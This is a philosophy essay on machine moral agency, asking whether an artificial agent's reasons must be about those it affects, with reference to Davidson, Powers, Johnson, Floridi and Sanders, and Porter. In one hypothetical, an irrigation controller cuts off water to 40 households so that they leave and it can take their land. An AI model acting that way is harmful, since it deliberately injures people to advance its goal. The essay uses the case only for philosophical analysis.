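# Must an artificial agent's reasons be about those it affects for it to be a moral agent?

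## Reasons, side effects and the question they raise

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and to which moral requirements apply. Ordinary adult humans are the standard case. A moral patient is a being whose harm or benefit matters morally for its own sake. This class is wider and includes newborn babies, though nobody thinks a baby does wrong by crying at night. Philosophers traditionally counted only human beings as moral agents, as Brey (2014) recounts in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, but since about 2000 a number of them have argued that some machines are moral agents too.

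Some people argue that a machine is a moral agent if it has beliefs and goals of its own, at least in some workable sense, and these cause it to act in ways that harm or help moral patients. Critics reply that these conditions aren't enough, because the machine's beliefs and goals may have been about something else entirely, such as rainfall or the price of wheat, and its reasons may not have involved the people it hurt at all. The two sides disagree about whether that absence matters. Some tools from the philosophy of action, most of which philosophers developed with humans in mind, help clarify this disagreement.

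### What makes something an agent

The dispute needs a definition of agency that leaves open whether an agent is a moral agent. A widely used one comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, philosophers who argue that organised groups such as companies and governments can be agents in their own right. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes it from their 2011 book and builds on it to discuss machines. For List and Pettit, an agent has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment, motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to process both and to intervene when the environment fails to match what it requires. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) treats these three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

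List and Pettit's own example, which Pettit (2023) retells, is a robot that sets bottles upright. The robot has a standing goal that bottles be upright, and in each new situation it has to register that a bottle is lying on its side and then act to set it upright. A thermometer doesn't qualify because, although it registers the temperature in a sense, it doesn't act to bring about any particular temperature. In Gudmunsen's view, robot vacuum cleaners do qualify, because they map the room and adapt their cleaning to the map, and so do chatbots and even word processors. This standard is low enough to include most animals, though it excludes rocks and hurricanes, and it doesn't settle anything about morality.

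Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in a 2004 paper that Gudmunsen also discusses, define an agent without reference to beliefs or desires. They require only that a system interact with its environment, change its own state without outside prompting, and change the rules by which it does so. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency more broadly still, as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. Neither definition is much use here, because one can't ask what an agent's reasons are about unless the agent has states that are about something. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, requires more than List and Pettit do. He thinks an agent should also have some coherence, so that it doesn't undermine with one output what it aims to achieve with another. That seems a sensible addition, though nothing below depends on it.

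### What a state does and what it is about

Philosophers call beliefs, desires, fears and intentions "intentional states" because they are about something, not because they involve doing things on purpose. Brey shows how such states help explain action with the example of John, who drinks some milk because he fears he is dehydrating and believes milk will quench his thirst. When John blinks, the sand in his eye is enough to explain it, without reference to any intentional state.

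The content of an intentional state is what the state is about and how the state presents it. For example, "The pressure fell at the east valve" and "a family ran a bath" may describe the same event, but a system could represent the event in the first way without being able to represent it in the second.

A state's functional role is what it does between a system's inputs and outputs, which is distinct from its content. The belief that the tank is full and the desire that it be full have the same content, but a gauge reading produces the belief, while the desire starts the pump when the gauge reads low. A belief about the tank and a belief about the weather play the same general role but differ in content.

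List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines belief and desire in a way that machines can satisfy. A belief is a representation of what things are like. A desire is a representation of a target state, a ranking of possible states, or an assignment of values to them. Critics object that a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) may give different users inconsistent answers, and that its outputs may only fit its inputs statistically, with no stable belief behind them. List replies, drawing on the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, that an accurate representation of the world helps with prediction, so training a system to predict text may give it something that works as a belief, and that whether this has happened is largely an empirical question. Other critics say that talk of beliefs is a useful fiction and that the machine is really just a mechanism. List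 replies that a human being is also, at one level of description, a mechanism of cells and signals, and that people still vote and keep promises for reasons.

The second exchange is not over. Gudmunsen's definition of agency leaves open whether a machine literally has beliefs or whether it is only useful to speak as if it does. Some philosophers doubt that, even in humans, believing is a form of representing and beliefs play a causal role in action. Hunter rejects both ideas in *The Nature of Believing*. But both sides of the dispute over moral agency can grant that a machine has beliefs and goals. They disagree about whether it matters what those beliefs and goals are about.

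List and Pettit's definition of an agent requires something that depicts the environment, something that sets a target, and something that connects the two. It doesn't limit which parts of the environment the agent depicts or what the target is, so a robot whose depictions and target involve only bottles is still fully an agent.

### Acting for a reason

The standard account of acting for a reason comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, whose 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" opens the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. He called the pair the primary reason. He used "pro attitude" broadly, to cover wants and urges as well as moral views, aesthetic principles and economic prejudices, and it needn't involve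 any judgement that the act is worth doing. His example is a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it a good idea, even as he gives in.

So far this explains only how a reason makes an act intelligible. Davidson's second claim was that the primary reason causes the act. His main argument was that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a driver approaching a turn knows he ought to signal, and raises his arm. He had a reason to signal, but if he was in fact waving to a friend, that wasn't why he raised his arm. Something has to account for the "because" in "he raised his arm because he wanted to signal", and Davidson saw no better candidate than causation.

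List gives the causal part a form that is easy to apply to machines. A state is the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without that state, and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances.

*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson as the main person responsible for making the causal view dominant in the philosophy of action, though some philosophers have always dissented. A 2002 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some who think that explaining an act means showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible in the agent's own eyes. It also mentions others who think that acting with an intention involves a directedness towards goals that doesn't reduce to causal guidance. Glock instead sees the problem in what a reason is. For Davidson, a reason is a mental state, a believing or a desiring. On the opposing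 view, it is what the agent believes or desires, such as the rain rather than the believing that it will rain. The two views are compatible for most purposes. The belief and desire together explain the act, and their content gives the consideration for which the agent acted, which is the agent's motivating reason.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivates anyone. Gudmunsen borrows an example from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp. Alida thinks it is going to rain and brings an umbrella to work, so she has a motivating reason. But she may not have a normative one, because she could be wrong about the weather or about whether rain is a reason to bring an umbrella.

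In another of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson says the man did one thing, which can be described in four ways. Wanting to turn on the light gives his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, although the two were the same event. Reasons explain an act under some descriptions but not others, and they can easily leave side effects such as harm to other people unexplained.

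### Four controllers

Suppose a farming company leaves the irrigation of a valley to a machine. The machine tracks soil moisture, reservoir levels and weather, has the goal of a large harvest, and opens and shuts gates to achieve it. That makes it an agent by List and Pettit's definition. The most productive plan it can work out leaves 40 households without water. Suppose also that the machine could be built in any of four ways.

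1. Version 1 has no representation of the households. There are fields, channels and clouds in its picture of the valley, and no people.
2. Version 2 represents the households and correctly predicts that they will lose their water. The prediction has no weight in its choice of a plan.
3. Version 3 makes the same prediction and counts the households' loss against the plan.
4. Version 4 uses the loss as a means. Without water the households will leave, their leaving will free land, and the controller will plant it.

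Someone watching the channels could not tell Versions 1, 2 and 4 apart, because all three open the same gates at the same hour. Version 3 will choose the same plan if it gives the households little weight relative to the harvest, and a different one if it gives them more.

Davidson's account separates reasons from side effects. In both versions, the primary reason is a pro attitude towards productive plans together with a belief that this plan is the most productive. Version 2 also has a belief about the households, but that belief fails List's test for a difference-making cause, because the machine would open the same gates without it. So Version 2 knows more than Version 1 but makes this choice for the same reason. A machine can therefore have beliefs about people even if its reasons have nothing to do with them.

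A patient-referring reason is a motivating reason whose content includes an effect on a moral patient. Version 4 has one, since its belief that the plan will drive the households out is part of why it picks the plan. Version 3 has one whichever plan it chooses. When it spares the households, their loss is the reason. When it goes ahead anyway, their loss is still part of its reason, because it has a pro attitude towards the best balance of harvest against household loss and chooses the plan for that balance. Version 2, by contrast, acts only for the harvest.

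The loss of water also stands in a different relation to the act from one version to the next. A side effect is a result of an act that is neither the agent's goal nor its means to the goal. In Version 1 the loss is a side effect that the controller doesn't foresee, like the alerting of the prowler. In Version 2 the controller foresees it, as if the man at the switch had known about the prowler and not minded. It is still a side effect in Version 3 when that machine goes ahead, since the lost water does nothing for the harvest that the controller is after. In Version 4 it is a means. (Here the difference is there by stipulation. To find it in a machine that somebody else has built would take tests.)

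The fact that 40 households will go without water is a reason against the plan, whichever version of the machine is running. Version 1 misses this reason because it doesn't have the facts right, as Alida would if she were wrong about the weather. Version 2 has the facts right but doesn't treat them as a reason against the plan, as if Alida knew the weather but saw no reason to take an umbrella. Perhaps, though, the households' loss is a reason only for the company, whose managers could overrule the machine, and is no more a reason for the machine than it would be for a landslide that blocked the same channel. Asking whether the loss is a reason for the controller is therefore already asking whether moral requirements apply to it.

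### Referring to people without caring about them

Patient-referring reasons are not, as a class, kind. Davidson mentions a man who poisons his rival out of jealousy. The poisoner believes that his act will harm the rival, or remove the cause of his own agony, or redress an injustice, and at least in the first case his reason refers to the victim about as directly as a reason can. Version 4 is much like him, except that it bears the households no ill will and refers to them because their absence is useful to it.

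The same is true of helpful acts. Gudmunsen describes a person who helps someone only to stop their annoying requests. The helper's reason involves the other person, who does get helped, but Gudmunsen doesn't count it as a moral reason because it isn't a concern for that person. Davidson's James, who goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, is a milder case. He may enjoy pleasing her, think it right, or regard it as his duty. His reason involves his mother in each case, and we can't tell from his intention alone which is true.

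Version 3 comes closest to caring, but giving a loss weight in a calculation may not amount to caring about it. Someone could deny that it does and still agree that Version 3's reasons are about the households in a way that Version 2's are not.

### The question

Which of the four versions, if any, are moral agents?

How hard that is depends partly on the definition of moral agency. Brey describes a standard conception on which moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, are expected by others to keep to moral standards, and are responsible for what they do. Brey concludes that only rational adult humans qualify, which rules out all four controllers whatever their reasons. Gudmunsen's conditions, a capacity to respond to moral reasons and a capacity to be responsible, don't restrict the class to humans, but they also require more than beliefs, goals and effects.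 The thinner sense given at the start, a being that can do right or wrong and to which moral requirements apply, leaves more room for argument. In all of these senses, a moral agent can be a bad one. If Version 4 is a moral agent, it is very likely a bad one, and Gudmunsen points out that an agent able to respond to moral reasons doesn't stop being a moral agent by refusing to do so.

There are three main answers. On the effects view, which the philosopher Thomas Powers has stated as a definition, a moral agent needs only reasons of its own and real effects on patients, so all four versions qualify. On the content view, the agent's reasons must be about those it affects. This excludes Versions 1 and 2 but leaves Versions 3 and 4 as candidates, so the machine that drives people off their land has a better claim to be a moral agent than the one that never represented them. On the capacity view,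 a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons, even if it doesn't do so on a given occasion. We can't tell from the descriptions of the four machines whether they have this ability, because the descriptions cover only what each machine represents and weighs in making this plan. Version 2, for example, may have been able to give the households' loss due weight, or it may lack that ability altogether.

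## The view that an agent's own reasons and real effects are enough

Thomas Powers's definition of a moral agent has a close relative in an argument against machine moral agency. Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), listed five conditions that behaviour has to meet before we can evaluate it morally, and argued that computers meet only four of them. She drew on an unpublished manuscript that she and Powers had written together the year before. Powers later reached the opposite conclusion from much the same materials. The conditions are these:

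1. There is an agent with an internal state, made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states. These are mental states, one of them is an intending to act, and together they constitute a reason for acting.
2. There is an outward event, in which the agent moves its body in some way.
3. The internal state causes the outward event, and the movement is rationally directed at some state of the world.
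4. The outward behaviour has an outward effect.
5. The effect is on a patient, a recipient that the act can harm or help.

Only the fifth condition mentions the patient, as the one affected. The first condition describes the agent's inner states without restricting what they are about, and the third requires only that the movement be directed at some state of the world. Suppose a man shoots at a tin can on a fence and hits a woman he hasn't noticed. His beliefs and desires are about the can, he intends to hit it, those states make him pull the trigger, and the bullet injures a patient. He meets all five conditions. This result is acceptable because we do want to evaluate what he did, if only to ask whether he was careless. But it means that someone can meet all the conditions without thinking about the person he harms.

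Johnson thinks computers meet conditions 2 to 5 with little difficulty. Changes inside a computer cause changes on its screen or in other machines, and these can hurt someone, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine. She thinks computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states, and because they would not intend to act even if we stretched the word "mental" to cover the states they do have.

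Johnson locates freedom in intending. John and Jack may have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, including a desire to stop her from doing something reprehensible, and each may have a gun to hand. John fires and Jack doesn't, because only John forms the intention, and Johnson attributes that difference to John's freedom. She grants that some computers may be non-deterministic too, but thinks we cannot know whether they are non-deterministic in the way that matters morally. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, point out that she seems to assume a kind of free will incompatible with determinism, which exposes her account of human agents to the standard objections to that kind of free will.

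All of this concerns whether a computer can have the right sort of inner state. Johnson doesn't require this state to be about the patient, even in humans.

### Powers's argument

Powers made his case in a 2013 article in the journal *Topoi*, starting from materialism. He assumes that whatever allowed humans to become moral agents is physical and doesn't involve a soul, so a machine could in principle have everything a moral agent needs. This supports only the claim that a machine could be a moral agent. The rest of the article is about what such a machine would have to be like.

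He builds his conception of agency from four older ones, each of which adds something. On the plainest, an agent is a cause of some outcome, as an earthquake is. Aristotle adds deliberation before the act, and Kant adds a practical reason that can overrule inclination. From Davidson, Powers takes the causal account of acting for a reason, and he requires that one of the intentional states behind the act be an act of intending. His illustration is a man named Smith who embraces Jones because he wants to appear warm and inviting and believes that an embrace will make him appear so. (Jones may be glad of the hug, but Smith's reason is about how Smith looks.)

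Powers then defines a moral agent as one who "acts from her own reasons to cause harm or benefit" to a moral patient. He leaves the question of which beings are patients to moral theories.

The words "her own" matter a great deal for machines. Powers requires that the states actually be the machine's reasons, so he isn't content with Daniel Dennett's proposal that we treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires whenever this helps us predict it. He therefore separates external intentional states from internal ones. External states, such as the words of a warning on a screen, are about something because people made them and can read them. Internal states belong to the system itself and cause what it does. A computer that had only external states would have no reasons of its own.

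One objection to the idea that a computer could have the second kind of reason is that nobody will find a reason among the circuits. Powers answers that nobody will find one among the neurons either. If we put a man in a brain scanner to understand his odd behaviour, the images might mean something to a neuroscientist, but they wouldn't be his reasons, which belong to a different level of explanation. We also have direct access only to our own reasons, and infer other people's from what they say and do. So Powers thinks it unfair to demand that we look inside a machine to confirm that its states mean something to it, and he says he can think of no evidence that they don't.

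That reply removes a reason for denying that computers have internal states, but it gives little reason to think they do have them. The same reply could be made on behalf of a thermostat.

Powers also thinks a moral agent needn't be conscious. Beliefs, desires and plans are often among the contents of consciousness, but he argues that something can have contents without being conscious, as a book does. By his own distinction, though, the intentional states in a book are external, and a moral agent needs internal ones. The example doesn't show that internal states can exist without consciousness. Whether a moral agent must be conscious matters little to the dispute about what its reasons must be about, however, since a conscious controller could be just as oblivious to the households as an unconscious one.

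The last obstacle is that people write the programs, so a machine's representations may seem to be its programmers' reasons and not its own. Powers compares the machine to a child, who gets DNA from its parents and a good deal of instruction afterwards, but still grows up to act for its own reasons. Behdadi and Munthe think this comparison is a problem for anyone who would exclude machines merely because somebody designed them, since a condition that strict may also exclude humans. Johnson would presumably answer that parents don't usually make a child to do a particular job. In her view, even a program that learns does so only in the way its designers made it learn, and it always acts together with its designer and its user.

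### Two readings of the definition

Powers's definition can mean that the agent acts in order to cause harm or benefit, or that it acts for reasons of its own, whatever they are, and thereby causes harm or benefit. On the first reading, Smith's embrace doesn't make him a moral agent, because his purpose wasn't to do Jones good. On the second, it does, provided that Jones is better off for it.

Neither reading is a stricter version of the other. A poisoner whose powder turns out to be sugar has acted in order to harm his rival but has caused no harm, so he passes the test on the aim reading and may fail it on the result reading. On the result reading, all four of the farming company's controllers qualify once the households lose their water. On the aim reading, Version 4 qualifies because it deprives the households of water in order to drive them out, and Versions 1 and 2 don't. Version 3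 qualifies when it changes its plan to spare the households, but it is hard to see how it could qualify when it goes ahead, because it then gives their loss some weight without seeking it.

The surrounding text supports the result reading. Powers sums up his composite account by saying that agents are moral agents when the effects of their actions harm or benefit patients. In the next paragraph he writes that computer agency becomes moral agency when "reason-caused behaviors have morally relevant effects on patients." Neither sentence limits what the reasons are about.

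Powers's example of a lethal computer fits both readings. The computer kills Jones, and Powers lists the representations involved: that Jones stands at certain coordinates, that Jones is to be killed, and that lethal force is to be used. Those reasons are clearly about Jones. But Powers concludes that we need to know whether the computer's intentional states caused harm to a patient, and a computer that had run Jones over while delivering a parcel would also pass that test. He later remarks that the agent must represent patients if they are to become part of its reasons, which favours the aim reading. Still, the result reading matches what he says when he states his view, and only that reading makes the effects view a distinct position.

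### The case for the effects view

One attraction of the view is that it adds little to the ordinary theory of action. Philosophers already have an account of what it is to act for a reason, and most already think that harm and benefit to moral patients matter morally. The effects view combines these ideas without requiring a special moral faculty or a special kind of motive, and it applies the same test to a person, a company and a machine.

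On this view, indifference is also no excuse. Suppose someone pours old solvent into a stream, thinking only about the cost of having it collected, and people downstream fall ill. If moral agency required reasons about those people, the polluter could say that he had none, and that what he did was therefore no more a moral matter than a landslide. It would be strange if people could escape morality by thinking less about their victims. Version 2 of the controller raises the same worry. It knows about the households and differs from Version 3 only in giving their loss no weight.

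The effects view also separates whether something is a moral agent from whether it is a good one. An agent can qualify easily on this view, and qualifying is not to its credit. We can then judge what it did by whatever standard we think right, and people who disagree about the standard can still agree on which agents to judge. A utilitarian will look at how much the 40 households suffered, while someone who thinks motives matter can examine the controller's reasons and find them inadequate. A person can do wrong without meaning any harm, which is some reason to prefer a definition that doesn't require a particular kind of motive.

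I think this last argument is the strongest of the three for the view, but it shows less than it seems to.

The polluter's case shows that a person's act can be wrong even if the person's reasons aren't about those it affects. But people have much more than reasons and effects, including the ability to notice whom they might hurt, and the case may be convincing because the polluter has that ability.

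### Positions that ask for less

Other writers don't require a moral agent to have reasons at all. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent needs no mental states, free will or responsibility. They define an agent by its interactivity, autonomy (here just the ability to change state unprompted) and adaptability (the ability to change its own rules). Such an agent is a moral agent if its acts can cause moral good or evil.

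Whether a system meets the criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer takes into account. Floridi illustrates this with a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961, which learns noughts and crosses using matchboxes and beads. Each of about 300 positions has a box of coloured beads that stand for possible moves, and the machine moves by drawing a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move the machine made. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads, so good moves become more likely. To someone watching a single game, the machine appears interactive and autonomous. Over a whole tournament it also appears to adapt, so the observer sees an agent. An observer who can look into the boxes sees a fixed procedure for moving beads, and the machine no longer appears adaptable.

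*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, criticises this dependence on the observer. It contrasts the user's view of a system with that of the designer, who can see whether a table that the system cannot modify controls its behaviour. The paper concludes that a system controlled this way is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

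Floridi answers the objection that one can't sensibly blame a matchbox machine or an email filter by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for some good or evil if it is the source of it. Responsibility also requires the right intentional states, and it makes praise or blame appropriate. When a search-and-rescue dog finds a missing walker and saves her life, the search is a game to the dog, and we don't hold it morally responsible. Floridi still counts the dog as a moral agent because the good came from it. Oedipus, who tried not to kill his father but did, was accountable but not responsible.

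Neither this position nor the effects view requires the dog to be trying to help anyone. Its reasons are presumably about the game, and the walker's rescue is a side effect of playing it well. Powers does require the dog to have reasons, which Floridi and Sanders do not. But their standard is stricter in another respect, since a controller that had beliefs and goals but never changed its own rules would meet Powers's standard and fail theirs.

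In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, James Moor (2007) sets an even lower bar, but makes a weaker claim about the agents that meet it. He distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. Ethical impact agents act in ways that have ethical consequences, intended or not. A computerised watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time, and so is a robotic camel jockey in Qatar, since its use reduces the need for slave boys to ride the camels. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like an aircraft's warning system. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information and work out what to do. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

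In a later version, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor calls impact agents ethical agents in the weakest sense, though he probably doesn't mean that they can do wrong. Wandmacher (2016) argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that Moor's weaker ethical agents aren't agents at all. Brey proposes the term "moral factors" for things in a network of people and artefacts that have moral implications, so that we can discuss them without calling them moral agents. His term seems to describe a watch better than "ethical agent" does.

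Johnson's example of a landmine helps show that the effects view doesn't count everything harmful as a moral agent. Soldiers bury a mine during a war, and years later a child steps on it and dies. The mine has an enormous effect on a patient, so if it is an agent of any sort, it is an impact agent. But it has no beliefs or goals, so Powers's definition excludes it, and it doesn't learn, so Floridi and Sanders's criteria exclude it too. Johnson traces the explosion to the designer and the soldiers as well as to the mine, although none of those people intended to kill that child. The effects view requires a real agent with real reasons, and its first problem is that so many things meet this requirement.

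### Who gets in

Version 1 of the controller wants a large harvest, believes that a certain plan will produce one, settles on the plan and opens the gates. If these states are its own, it has everything Powers requires of an agent, except perhaps the sort of deliberation that can overrule inclination. The loss of water to 40 households is the real effect that this view also requires for moral agency. Version 2 qualifies in the same way. Its prediction about the households doesn't affect whether it qualifies, because it isn't one of the reasons Version 2 acts on.

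The verdict on Version 2 is fairly easy to accept, because a human water manager who knew the plan would leave 40 families without water, and opened the gates for the sake of the wheat, would be doing wrong in a familiar way.

Version 1 is a harder case. The corresponding manager doesn't know that anybody lives in the valley. He too might do wrong by failing to check, but he could have checked, and he would have understood what he found. Version 1 cannot represent a household. Johnson observes that we don't hold people responsible for consequences they could not foresee, and Version 1 could never have foreseen this one. A defender can use Floridi's distinction to reply that the machine is the source of a wrong but isn't to blame for it. This reply is consistent, but it leaves us with a moral agent that could not be blamed for any harm it does to people, and one may wonder what "moral" then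 adds to "agent".

Suppose Version 1 had the same beliefs, goal and plan, and opened the same gates, but in a valley where no one lived downstream. On the result reading, it wouldn't be a moral agent there. It would become one if a family moved in, though nothing inside it had changed. Moor describes a comparable case, which he calls the Goodman agent. This is a program with the millennium bug, which stored years as two digits and so treated dates after 2000 as earlier than those in the late 1990s. It was an ethical impact agent until 2000 and an unethical one afterwards, though its code stayed the same. Such a change is tolerable in a classification of impacts, but odd in an account of what kind of being something is.

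The defender can avoid the oddity by defining a moral agent as one that *could* harm or benefit a patient by acting for its own reasons. The empty valley then makes no difference. But almost any agent could harm someone somewhere. List and Pettit's bottle robot could set a bottle of bleach upright within reach of a toddler, so this definition would make it a moral agent even if it only ever worked in a locked warehouse.

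This view also counts animals and small children as moral agents. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, holds that dogs perform acts and are agents, although only people can deliberate on reasons. A dog that knocks down an old man while chasing a ball has a goal and a belief about where the ball is, and it harms a moral patient. Floridi and Sanders accept that animals are moral agents. Powers appears not to accept every such case, because he says it would be very strange to call small children moral agents, even though he supposes they have intentional states. Yet a two-year-old who bites her brother to get a toy seems to act for her own reasons and to cause harm.

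Powers could use the Aristotelian and Kantian parts of his account to exclude the toddler, on the grounds that she doesn't yet deliberate or govern her inclinations. He does say that small children lack the rational capability for full agency. This would also exclude the dog and the bottle robot, but not a sufficiently sophisticated Version 1. However well that machine weighs its goals against one another and revises its plans for years ahead, it may still deliberate only about water and wheat, and not about the households. So a higher standard of rationality answers the complaint that the effects view admits toddlers and dogs, but not the separate complaint that it admits agents whose reasons leave out those they affect.

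A determined defender of the effects view will accept that Version 1 is a moral agent and say that we are reluctant to agree because we hear "moral agent" as a compliment or a licence to blame. This position is respectable and fits half of our opening definition, since Version 1 does, in a sense, do something bad. The other half was that moral requirements apply to a moral agent. The effects view explains how an act can have a victim, but does much less to explain why a requirement not to make victims should apply to a machine that cannot register that it has any.

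### Whether the effect condition can be set aside

In their review of the debate over artificial moral agents, Behdadi and Munthe restate Johnson's account with four conditions instead of five. The last is that the event has "some effect of moral importance". They explain that this condition ensures an entity actually exercises its moral agency in the situation, but say the point has no bearing on the debate and they will ignore it.

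There are good grounds for dropping the requirement of an actual effect. A woman alone in a cabin, affecting nobody, is still a moral agent, so an actual effect can't be part of what makes her one. The requirement also doesn't separate humans from machines. Johnson grants that computers harm and help patients, and she disagrees with their admirers about the inner states. If the debate is about which inner capacities a machine would need, both sides already agree about the effect.

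On the effects view, the effect is the only part of the definition that distinguishes moral agents from other agents. Behdadi and Munthe note that neither Johnson nor Floridi and Sanders distinguish rational agents from moral ones. Without the effect, anyone buttering a slice of toast would meet Johnson's remaining conditions. A definition that drops the effect therefore needs another condition to pick out moral agents. Himma's definition, which Behdadi and Munthe quote, requires that a moral agent deliberate about what it ought to do and correctly apply moral rules in paradigm cases. Another option is to require that the patient figure in the agent's reasons.

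Behdadi and Munthe are therefore right that an actual effect isn't necessary for being a moral agent and doesn't distinguish people from computers. But the condition still matters to the debate because it is the only one of Johnson's five that mentions a patient. If we drop it, we can no longer ask whether the first condition should have mentioned the patient.

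## The view that reasons must be about those affected

On the content view, an agent's reasons must be about those it affects. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, a University of York doctoral thesis, Porter (2021) makes this point against Powers and then tries to describe a machine that would meet the requirement.

Most of the thesis is about humans. Porter argues that when a machine such as a self-driving car causes a harm that nobody foresaw, the people who delegated the task to the machine are morally responsible, including those who designed and approved it. Machine moral agency is relevant because a human delegate sometimes shares responsibility with the person who delegated the task, and a machine might too if it were a moral agent. Porter thinks no current machine is one, but that a future machine could be.

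### The mosquito and the chess program

Porter starts by rejecting any definition of a moral agent that includes a malarial mosquito, a constraint she calls the mosquito test. A mosquito that bites a sleeping child has a goal, is plausibly sentient to some small degree, and may do the child grave harm, but it would be ludicrous to say that it acts immorally. In Porter's terms, the mosquito is a morally relevant agent because it can harm a member of the moral community, but it isn't a moral agent because it can't act for moral reasons. She thinks Floridi and Sanders confuse the two when they call an agent the "source" of an evil. The mosquito is the causal source of the child's fever, but the fever doesn't result from any practical reasoning about what to do to the child.

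Porter objects to Powers on similar grounds. For the sake of argument, she grants that machines can have internal intentional states and that these can be reasons that cause what the machines do, but she asks what those reasons would be about. A state may count as intentional because of its functional role, and it can play that role without referring to any patient. The effects on patients, she writes, "may be merely side-effects".

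This is a good objection to the effects view, but the mosquito isn't the best example of it. A mosquito also can't deliberate or plan, so someone who thinks moral agency requires deliberation can exclude it without mentioning content. The mosquito's states may also be about the child. The malaria is a side effect, but the mosquito is looking for a warm body to take blood from, and the child is that body. If its reasons still aren't about a patient in the sense that matters, this must be because they present the child only as warmth and a meal, not as somebody it could hurt. So on the content view, it must matter how a reason presents a patient as well as which patient it picks out.

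A chess program is a clearer example. Powers takes it from the computer scientist Herbert Simon to illustrate a machine with intentionality of its own. Simon said that the program's moves show that it intends to beat its opponent. Suppose the program moves its pieces with a mechanical arm, a child reaches across the board, and the arm breaks her finger. The program plans many moves ahead and had an excellent reason to put its rook on that square. If having reasons and affecting someone are enough for moral agency, breaking her finger makes the program a moral agent. That seems wrong, and this time a lack of planning can't be the explanation. A better explanation is that the program's reasons were about rooks and pawns. Even its "opponent" is only a source of moves, and replacing that opponent with another computer would make no difference to the program.

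The content view can also explain why moral requirements don't apply to the chess program. Many moral requirements are requirements to take account of what one's acts do to others. The chess program could comply with a requirement not to hurt people only by luck, because the fact that a move will hurt someone could not be among its reasons. Himma, whom Porter groups with Powers, ties moral agency to accountability, and it is hard to see what the program could be accountable for beyond the quality of its chess.

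### Porter's argument from altruism

Porter calls her own proposal the argument from other-regarding function. It has four premises:

1. An autonomous system has a goal, or a set of goals.
2. It could learn in its environment to put its own goal second in order to help a moral patient meet hers.
3. If it did this in the right conditions, it would be acting morally.
4. An agent that can act morally is a moral agent.

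A system that behaved this way would therefore be a moral agent, though Porter concedes it would be a "thin and bloodless" one.

The first premise gives the machine a goal of its own. Porter understands altruism as help that involves some loss to the helper, so a machine can be altruistic only if it has a goal that helping sets back. She distinguishes the machine's goal, such as maximising a mathematical reward, from the purpose its makers have for it, such as driving without collisions. The makers choose both, but Porter thinks the goal can still be the machine's own. If her employer set her the goal of making 100 widgets a day, it would still become her goal.

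For the second premise, Porter imagines a self-driving car called Myrtle on its way to a supermarket. Myrtle detects a person lying on the pavement beside a pushchair and three small children. It leaves the route it had worked out as safest and best, stops beside the person and calls an ambulance. Porter says that to do this, a machine would have to detect people's goals and interests and judge correctly, and not just by accident, whether they were being met. She claims only that this is physically possible, and grants that it would be extremely hard in practice.

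She would also like the machine to pick up the behaviour without anyone training it to help. Strictly, the content view doesn't need this, since two machines could have reasons with the same content but different histories. But without some such requirement, the content condition may be too easy to meet. A car that detects pedestrians and brakes for them already has states about moral patients that change what it does. So does a program that uses formal methods to estimate utility, which *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives as an example of Moor's explicit ethical agents. Porter can say that ordinary braking is part of the car's assigned task, whereas Myrtle's detour is not.

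The third premise connects behaviour to reasons. We can't easily settle whether a machine acts for moral reasons by looking for the reasons themselves, so Porter looks for more visible behaviour that would imply them, as Alan Turing did for intelligence with his imitation game. She proposes help that requires some sacrifice from the helper. She argues that if Myrtle stopped, we would have to credit it with at least rudimentary intentional states, including an intention to help.

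So "other-regarding" has two meanings in the thesis. In the criticism of Powers, it describes what a reason is about. In Porter's own argument, it describes a function, meaning a pattern of behaviour and the part it plays among other agents. Here she draws on the philosopher David Wong, who holds that a morality must promote cooperation between people and help individuals flourish, and she extends both conditions to machines. The most natural way to reconcile the two meanings is to treat the function as evidence of what the agent's reasons are about.

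The strength of that evidence depends on why Myrtle stops. Porter suggests that a machine might notice people putting others first and learn the pattern from them. Or it might calculate that responding to others as patients will serve its goal better over time, even if it falls short of that goal now. In support, she cites Peter Danielson's 1992 experiments with virtual robots, in which robots that cooperated and returned favours did better than uncooperative ones in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, though Danielson had programmed them to cooperate. Porter expects the reply that a machine isn't altruistic if it helps others because doing so serves its own goal. She answers that altruism serves human goals too, and that a behaviour can be moral even if it has an evolutionary explanation.

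Her answer works if the benefit to the machine only explains how it came to be helpful. Parental love may have evolved because it spreads the parents' genes, but a father who sits up with a sick child isn't thinking about his genes. Her answer works less well if Myrtle does the calculation in the street, because its own long-term reward is then part of its reason for stopping. In that case Myrtle resembles Gudmunsen's helper, who wants the annoying requests to stop. Myrtle's reason still involves the person on the pavement, but only as a means to that reward.

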